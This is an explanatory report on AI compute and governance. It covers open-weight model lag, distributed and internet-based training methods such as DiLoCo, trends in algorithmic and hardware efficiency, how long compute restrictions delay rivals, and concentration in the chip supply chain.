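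The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones. But this lag gives defenders little protection against abilities that open-weight models already have. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that measure, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six versions.

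Most of these models need a server, but smaller ones run on a gaming computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models able to fit on a single gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card in question was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight it can hold about 40 billion parameters, along with 8,000 tokens of stored context. The lag depended on the measure:

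| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choosing between two models' replies) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that explanation, since it is the only one of the four not based on set questions. Models that reason before answering also need more memory. They can write 20,000 tokens at a time, and Epoch AI estimates that storing that much context would take 15 gigabytes, leaving room on the card for only about 25 billion parameters. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI's list of its research on open-weight models showed no newer estimate for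 gaming cards, so the finding may no longer hold.

A model on a private machine is also out of its developer's reach, which makes it harder to shut down.

### More computation for a better result

A model often does better if it reasons for longer before answering or if many copies share a task, but both take more hardware or time. The gain can be small. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 83.2 alone and 86.3 as a "swarm", a mode in which it can divide a task among up to 300 agents.

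Live Science reported a much larger example in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. One agent working at the same rate would have needed about 100 years.

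It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the number of agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A good starting idea might have saved a lot of searching. Even so, few organisations could have run 10,000 agents at once. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need about 34 of Epoch AI's racks, or 2,400 chips, to run that many, if each agent wrote 35 tokens a second with 128,000 tokens of context. OpenAI's model may well be larger.

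A group with one rack could do the same amount of computation in about four months if it had an equally capable model and the agents could run in turns instead of all at once. Someone running one agent at a time on a gaming card would need most of a lifetime, even if the card could generate 50 tokens a second.

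## Can training be spread across many sites or over the internet?

Large AI companies want to train single models across several of their own data centres because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Start-ups and volunteers want to pool small machines over the ordinary internet so that people who cannot afford a data centre can train a large model together. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call the first approach "distributed" and the second "decentralised", and say that policy debates often confuse them. Companies already train frontier models at more than one site. Training over the internet also works, but the largest published run used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

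### One company with several data centres

The simplest way to train across distant sites is data parallelism, with a copy of the model at each site. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings this way, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites both cases and assesses whether the method could support a 10-gigawatt run, which would need more power than the largest US power plant can produce.

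The design puts data centres beside 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern US, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. This takes about 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Each update covers 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the run must complete an update every 4.8 seconds.

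The gradients consist of 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link carrying 6 × 10^15 bits a second between neighbouring sites would send them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal would take another 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 kilometres. Even if every chip sat idle during each exchange, the run would take less than five days longer than at a single site.

That link would have thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, but it would add less than 1% to the cost of constructing the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the cable would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million.

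Companies still prefer big campuses. Long links can fail, building in several states requires several sets of permits, and a single campus can run any future training method that needs more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to spread a run out only when they can't get enough power in one place, probably at around 10 gigawatts. Local power shortages are therefore unlikely to stop training runs from growing.

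Some companies have started building clusters and networks that span multiple sites. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Amazon's Rainier cluster spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of its chips serve users, and Anthropic trains on some of them in the evening, when demand falls. The report doesn't establish that any single training run used chips in more than one state. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes networks that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing to connect chips in different buildings and regions.

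### Why the ordinary internet is too slow

Volunteers have no dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen if they trained a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, by simply exchanging gradients at every update. DeepSeek V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 63 million tokens per update, that makes about 235,000 updates. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, and averaging the gradients means moving about twice the size of the model over it:

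2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

At 8 days per update, the whole run would take about 5,000 years, however fast the volunteers' chips were.

### Exchanging less, and less often

The main remedy is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its copy of the model by itself for a number of updates, called inner steps. Five hundred is about the most that the researchers found workable. The copies drift apart during this time, because they learn from different text. Then comes an outer step, which brings them back together:

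1. Each site subtracts its current weights from the weights that all the sites last shared.
2. The sites average these differences.
3. An outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights.
4. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared weights and goes back to training alone.

The outer optimiser also adds part of the updates from earlier rounds to each new one, which produces a much better model than plain averaging. With 500 inner steps per round, the sites communicate one five-hundredth as often as they would if they synchronised after every step.

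When the sites do communicate, though, they still have to send everything at once, and their chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged the fragments at different times, so that the link carries less data at once. They also let the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit, mixing in the result a few steps later, and cut each number sent from 32 bits to 4. In their simulations of a 100-billion-parameter model, the chips spent 95% of their time computing with a link of 1 to 5 gigabits a second, whereas ordinary data parallelism needed 300 gigabits a second to achieve this.

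These techniques depend on each other. When *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without dividing the model into fragments, training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

It is possible to compress the differences much further by sending only the largest ones. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, sent one number in every 64. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits to mark its position, which comes to about 0.22 bits per parameter, or 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits. Throwing away the other 63 numbers for good would damage the model, so each site keeps a running record of what it has not sent:

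- sent = compressed version of (new difference + 0.95 × old leftover)
- new leftover = new difference + 0.95 × old leftover − sent

This is called error feedback. A small correction that keeps pointing the same way builds up in the leftover until it is big enough to send.

The table applies these methods to the 671-billion-parameter example, keeping Epoch AI's assumptions about the connection and counting communication time only.

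| Method | Exchanges | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update, 32 bits per number | 235,000 | 8 days | 5,000 years |
| Every 500 updates, 32 bits | 470 | 8 days | 11 years |
| Every 500 updates, 4 bits | 470 | 1 day | 16 months |
| Every 30 updates, Covenant-72B's compression | 7,800 | 1.4 hours | 15 months |

Fifteen months is still a long wait, but a connection twice as fast would halve it, and doing some of the communication while computation continues would also shorten it. Nobody has tested these combinations on a model of this size.

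The methods described so far make every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google system that avoids this wait. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready, combines them, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends back the result. If a site fails, the others carry on. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, eight independent groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that can drop broken chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Those links are slow for a data centre but far faster than a home connection, so the system is mainly useful to companies,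 which could use it to combine spare chips of different ages.

### Splitting the model itself

All of these methods require every site to hold the whole model. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which rules out anyone with only a gaming card. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each participant a few layers. Participants must then send intermediate results over the internet for every piece of text. This is a lot of communication, but it shrinks relative to the arithmetic as models grow, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data that leaves it and quadruples the arithmetic inside it.

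In *AGORA*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind that they built at the company Pluralis Research. They trained the model so that the data passing between layers has a restricted form, which makes it about a hundred times smaller. Machines that hold the same layers stay roughly in agreement by averaging a small part of their weights in the background. Other programs route text around machines that are slow or have dropped out. No participant ever has the complete model.

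### Reinforcement learning with old weights

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the machines that generate attempts at tasks need to receive little except new weights. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits a second. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets the machines keep generating attempts with weights that are a few updates old, often two to five, while the new ones download.

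Prime Intellect, a start-up, used this method for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest reinforcement learning run over the internet as of December 2025. More than 800 machines generated attempts for training an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The run discarded groups of attempts that had all scored the same, since there was nothing to learn from them. As a result, generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights. It is less clear whether the run improved the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although they note that the fault may lie in how people do reinforcement learning generally.

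### What more copies cost in quality

DiLoCo changes how a model is trained, so the finished model can be worse. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on the same amount of text, using different numbers of copies of each model that exchanged results every 30 steps. The table shows how much the error in predicting text changed compared with ordinary training.

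| Copies | 35 million parameters | 550 million | 2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.7% | +1.1% |

More copies make the model worse, though bigger models suffer less. Even these small percentages matter, because reducing prediction error takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from the same study that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If the pattern continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a single cluster. But going from eight copies to 10,000 is a very large extrapolation, and the penalty might shrink for large models, as it does in the table. Communicating less often also increases the compute needed. According to *intellect 1 release*, a forum post, Prime Intellect needed 20% more compute to match a single cluster when it trained a 1.1-billion-parameter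 model on four machines that exchanged results every 125 steps.

The penalty depends on the number of copies of the model, not the number of chips. A company with five giant sites would need only five copies and would lose very little. A network of gaming computers would need either thousands of copies or a pipeline.

### The runs so far

The table lists the main published runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. The compute figures come from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

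| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

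Covenant-72B, the most impressive of these, was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At least 70 participants joined, with about 17 contributing at a time. Because strangers might cheat, a program checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain handled the rewards. The chips computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was about 82%, with a model one-seventh the size.

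On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 and Covenant-72B scored 67.1. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B in a normal data centre, scored 65.6. The comparison with Llama 2 doesn't show that internet training is as efficient, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Covenant AI had better training data to choose from. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

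Pluralis-8B is much smaller but used more ordinary equipment. It was trained in 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have. Pluralis had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer cards.

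Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes an early, partial run by the company Macrocosmos on a 100-billion-parameter model, at about 65% of data-centre speed. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced. Its model has the most parameters, but the run used 48 A100 chips in five US data centres. Those chips would need more than three years to do as much computation as Covenant-72B took, at the 30% of peak speed that Cruz reports.

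### Is internet training catching up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet training runs used about one-thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier runs. But the compute used by internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet could grow a great deal but was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because somebody has to supply the chips. The biggest volunteer computing project ever was Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly half of what it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. Kryś and colleagues warn that simulating proteins is very different from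 training a model, so even this estimate may be too generous. Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent, since its miners have bought about $30 billion of equipment. Their machines can't train AI models, but the same money would pay for a site of about a gigawatt.

The runs published since then support the doubts more than the trend. Twentyfold growth from Consilience would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, already under way when Epoch AI wrote, used less than a tenth of that, and Pluralis-8B was smaller than INTELLECT-1. A single slow year could be chance, and a larger run may be in progress. Still, Grok 4, which is well over a year old, used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

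The network behind Covenant-72B may also be weaker than Epoch AI's estimate of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the training run. At that speed, training Llama 3.1 405B would take about 18 years.

In early 2026, internet training reached roughly the level of a good open-weight model from 2023, and better chips and algorithms will keep making any given level of ability cheaper to reach. Even if internet training always stays far behind the frontier, it could eventually produce any particular ability that a government is worried about.

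### What governments could still see

Spreading a training run over several data centres does little to hide it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would hold about 110,000 chips, several times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all their locations. A government could track what those companies buy, but it would have to add up each owner's chips across sites, because a rule based on the size of each building could miss a large run split among smaller ones.

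Distributed training is harder to oversee when the chips are rented. Kryś and colleagues worry about "compute structuring", in which a customer divides a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough computation to trigger a legal duty. Methods that need less communication make this more practical, and detecting it would require the cloud companies to share information. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 conference paper, Robi Rahman argues that distributed training could weaken rules that cover only large clusters, and that chip tracking and whistleblowing would help.

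Training over the internet may leave no large building to find and no single owner to regulate, and a network that nobody controls could be hard to switch off. Epoch AI concludes that rules that rely on watching big data centres cannot reach training runs small enough for such projects to carry out. For now, that means only small runs. Anyone can also download an open-weight model that is far better than Covenant-72B, so internet training adds little to what is already out of control. It would matter more if companies stopped publishing such models.

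Distributed training methods change where the chips can be but don't reduce how many are needed, so Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls remain relevant. The methods may even require more chips. At 63% efficiency, a network like Pluralis's needs 1.6 times the computing power of a data centre to do the same work in the same time. A country that is short of chips can benefit from combining those it has in different cities, but it will still be short of chips. The methods do weaken controls that rely on limiting how fast chips can communicate over long distances. Kryś and colleagues suggest paying more attention to memory and to the links inside a server, which the methods still depend on.

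Reinforcement learning may be the bigger problem for oversight. Heim and Pilz are reassured partly because training needs large sites and conspicuous amounts of fibre, but the step in reinforcement learning where a model generates attempts at tasks requires neither. A group could avoid the expensive initial training by downloading a strong open-weight model, then improve it on scattered machines. INTELLECT-2 did this with a model of only 32 billion parameters, with doubtful results.

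## Will better algorithms make large data centres unnecessary?

Better algorithms and better chips both reduce the number of chips a training run needs, which distributed training does not. Together they have cut the cost of training a model of a given ability by roughly three-quarters each year. But the biggest data centres have kept growing, because their owners use the savings to train better models.

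### How fast training gets cheaper

The usual estimate is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derived this estimate from more than 200 results on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

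Later estimates tend to be higher, and they are very uncertain. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Some researchers pick a level of ability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so these trends rest on a few models and can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute, which at face value means progress of 244 million-fold a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems, but Ho's version assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, counting better training data and all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

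The price of computation falls more slowly. Epoch AI earlier estimated that a dollar buys about 1.37 times as much computing power each year. Its *Chip performance per dollar* puts the figure at 1.49 times a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Most of that gain came at once, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips after mid-2024.

At 3 × 1.37, or about 4.1-fold a year, the computing for a $100 million training run would cost:

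- $24 million after one year
- $5.9 million after two years
- $1.4 million after three years

If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, as Ho guesses, repeating a $100 million training run three years later would cost $39,000. The ends of Ho's interval give $4.9 million and about $300. The $300 figure is hard to believe, and Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce even tenfold progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly rate would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, but the two designs are not that different.

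If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would become 125 times larger over the same three years. Epoch AI finds that their cost has risen 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million run would rise to $4.3 billion.

These rates describe the best methods available, and a particular group may not achieve them. Covenant-72B roughly matched the performance of Llama 2 70B, which was about two and a half years older. At an efficiency gain of threefold a year, it should have needed about a sixteenth of Llama 2's compute, but it used more than half. Training over the internet wastes some compute, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

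### Why the price of using AI falls faster

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

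This is the price of using a finished model, so it does not conflict with the fourfold figure for training. It also reflects smaller models, better software for serving many users at once, and models that need fewer tokens to reach an answer. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the calculation covers both the number of tokens a model uses on a task and the price per token.

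Changes in profit margins also affect prices. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a fall of five- to tenfold a year and attributes it to competition, better chips and better algorithms. Tuning models for popular tests may also exaggerate the fall. A government that wants to know how soon a rival could train a model should therefore not use the 13-fold figure.

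Hardware improvements may help less with running models than with training them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Chip prices doubled about every five years, so arithmetic speed per dollar doubled every two years and memory speed per dollar only about every ten. Writing a reply depends mainly on memory speed, so over most of this period savings on this step had to come from software. That may be changing, because the newest chips have improved more for agent work than for arithmetic.

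### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can learn from the teacher's scores for every possible next token, which contain much more information than the single token that appeared in the original text. A developer who has only paid access to the teacher can still train the student on its written answers.

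Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% figure excludes the compute already used to train the teacher.

Collecting answers from a teacher model also takes little compute. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* mentions a 20-billion-token set of example answers, used to train the open model Olmo 3, as something a developer could build this way. Generating that many tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the compute used to train it. Using the answers well is harder. Researchers have often found that text from a particular teacher unexpectedly makes the student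 model worse, so a laboratory that copies others still needs skilled staff and chips for experiments.

Distillation makes it cheaper to reproduce abilities that existing models already have, but it does little for a company trying to train the world's best model, because there is no better model to learn from. It therefore shortens the time a leading company stays ahead, but that company still needs a large data centre.

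### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs need not close the gap between large and small developers. In their model, money buys computation at a rate that depends on the chips, and computation buys performance at a rate that depends on the algorithms. An improvement in either has two effects:

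- The access effect: reaching a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys higher performance, including for those with the largest budgets.

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and a follower can spend $1 million. If better algorithms cut the cost of training 4.1-fold a year, the follower can afford to train the leader's original model after 3.3 years. By then, the leader can spend the same $100 million on a run that would originally have cost $10 billion. The leader still reaches new abilities first, with the follower 3.3 years behind.

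Leading AI companies also spend more each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This could change if money or electricity runs short. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, a forum post from May 2025, includes a guess that growth in frontier training compute would slow to about 3.5-fold a year. The leaders' advantage would then grow more slowly, while existing capabilities would keep getting cheaper.

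A lead can also stop mattering. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them. A similar limit may apply to some dangerous abilities. If a model can already guide someone through making a weapon, a better model elsewhere does little to reduce the danger unless it helps with defence. But when AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can bring most of the profit. A government worried about weapons should therefore focus mostly on the access effect, while one worried about falling behind a rival should focus mostly on the performance effect.

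### Do the gains depend on having a lot of compute?

The access effect would be weaker if better algorithms mainly helped people who already had large clusters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improvements with older methods, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. The improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

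Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models grow. Around 2017, developers began to replace LSTMs, which read text in order and carry forward a running summary, with Transformers, which use attention instead. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between more parameters and more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain they could explain.

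If they are right, the threefold rate overstates algorithmic progress for someone with a few chips. Some of the apparently steady invention would have come from larger training runs, which let developers get more out of a few old ideas. Cutting off a country's compute would then also deny it some of the algorithmic gains.

However, the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about frontier models depend on extending the trend across several orders of magnitude. The study also didn't test better training data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the progress. In early 2026, Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Developers with few chips can improve their data too, although generating artificial training text takes compute.

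Finding new methods may also require large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Developers who copy a proven method can skip the failed trials, so restricting their compute will slow their own discoveries more than their copying.

### Could existing chips suddenly become much more powerful?

A "hardware overhang" is a large stock of chips that people don't yet know how to use well. If someone found an algorithm a hundred times as efficient, the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B could do the work of about 1.6 million. Anyone who already had such a cluster could get this increase without building anything, and limits on new chips would come too late to prevent it.

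A pause in training could create an overhang too. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. If companies stopped large training runs for two years but kept buying chips and improving algorithms at the usual rate of threefold a year, capacity would grow nearly sevenfold and algorithmic efficiency ninefold. The first run after the pause could then use the equivalent of about 60 times as much compute as the last run before it. A pause that also limited chip production would lead to a smaller jump, but would be harder to negotiate.

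Sudden efficiency gains of about tenfold have some precedent. Ho cites a study that found early reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were roughly ten times more efficient on some mathematics and science tests. The switch to Transformers brought a larger gain, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 77-fold for 2017 levels of compute, but developers took years to get the full benefit. Neither case is a precedent for a thousandfold gain overnight. If a breakthrough worked best at large scale, as Transformers did, the owners of the biggest clusters would benefit first, and a government could still find them.

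AI systems that do research might speed this up. The worry is a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. Researchers usually model this by estimating how much efficiency improves when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up by itself if efficiency more than doubles, and fades if it less than doubles. Estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho leans against an explosive speed-up, because the best gains may need larger training runs, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a year at about 15%.

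Ho gave that estimate in February 2026, and AI use in research has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month by October. In a July report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. Those researchers would also need many chips, so even a fast loop would probably start in large data centres, though the resulting methods might then work in much smaller ones.

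### What the human brain suggests

The brain shows that a physical system can reach human-level ability on about 20 watts. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates the computing power needed to match it. One method starts with the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is unlikely to be needed.

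If the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the peak rate of one H100, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, a fortieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That would mean today's training methods use far more computation than learning requires.

But this is weak evidence about what will happen. The thirty-year figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to produce the structure a newborn's brain already has. Memory is another problem. If each of the brain's roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses took one byte to store, the lower number would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. Carlsmith also stressed that the right software might be very hard to create. The brain is a reason not to assume that advanced AI will always need a huge data centre, but we can't infer from it when a small one will be enough.

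### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose a restriction leaves a rival with a fixed amount of compute, k times less than the leader used to reach some new ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of g each year, the rival can reach it after

log k / log g years

| Annual fall in compute needed | Delay with 10 times less compute | Delay with 100 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
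| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

A restriction on compute has to become much tighter to gain a little more time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, doubling the compute gap adds less than eight months. As efficiency improves, a legal threshold fixed in FLOP also misses more of the models with a given ability each year.

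The real delay may be shorter than the formula gives. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At the threefold rate, a tenfold gap should mean a lag of about two years, yet the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by only a few months on general benchmarks. Total spending is a poor guide to the size of individual training runs, and benchmarks may overstate how capable the followers' models are. But distillation and published methods probably also help followers catch up faster. And if a developer releases a model's weights, or someone steals them, others can use the model without training it themselves.

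Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to learn from leading developers which dangerous abilities are coming and to prepare defences before those abilities spread. One such defence is to use the best models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They warn that biological weapons may be much harder to defend against, and that governments may need ways to restrict the spread of abilities that pose this kind of threat.

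## Who controls the infrastructure, and why does that give them leverage?

Governments can restrict compute only if they can reach the companies that supply it, and there are few such companies. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, another makes nearly all of those chips, and three make the fast memory that goes beside them. A few technology companies own much of the supply of finished chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use.

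### Making an AI chip

Grunewald and Phenicie report in *How AI Chips Are Made* that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Google introduced the first four generations of its TPU at intervals of 15 to 27 months. Nvidia is by far the biggest designer. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips and over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. But Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips, so large buyers already have alternatives, and Nvidia is probably the easiest link in the supply chain to replace.

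Most chip designers own no factories. They send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon, in a process that takes hundreds of steps. For each layer, a machine uses ultraviolet light to print a pattern on a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals remove the material the pattern leaves uncovered. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes much simpler chips, was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%.

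Switching from TSMC to Samsung would be slow. Engineers design each chip for one factory's process, so they would have to redo much of their work, which could take another year. Samsung would also have to build the capacity. Its contract chipmaking brought in $3.3 billion that quarter, against TSMC's $40.2 billion. TSMC is also expanding fast. It spent $40.6 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A rival would need many years to match it. TSMC's new plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany will reduce its customers' dependence on Taiwan, but those customers will still depend on TSMC just as much.

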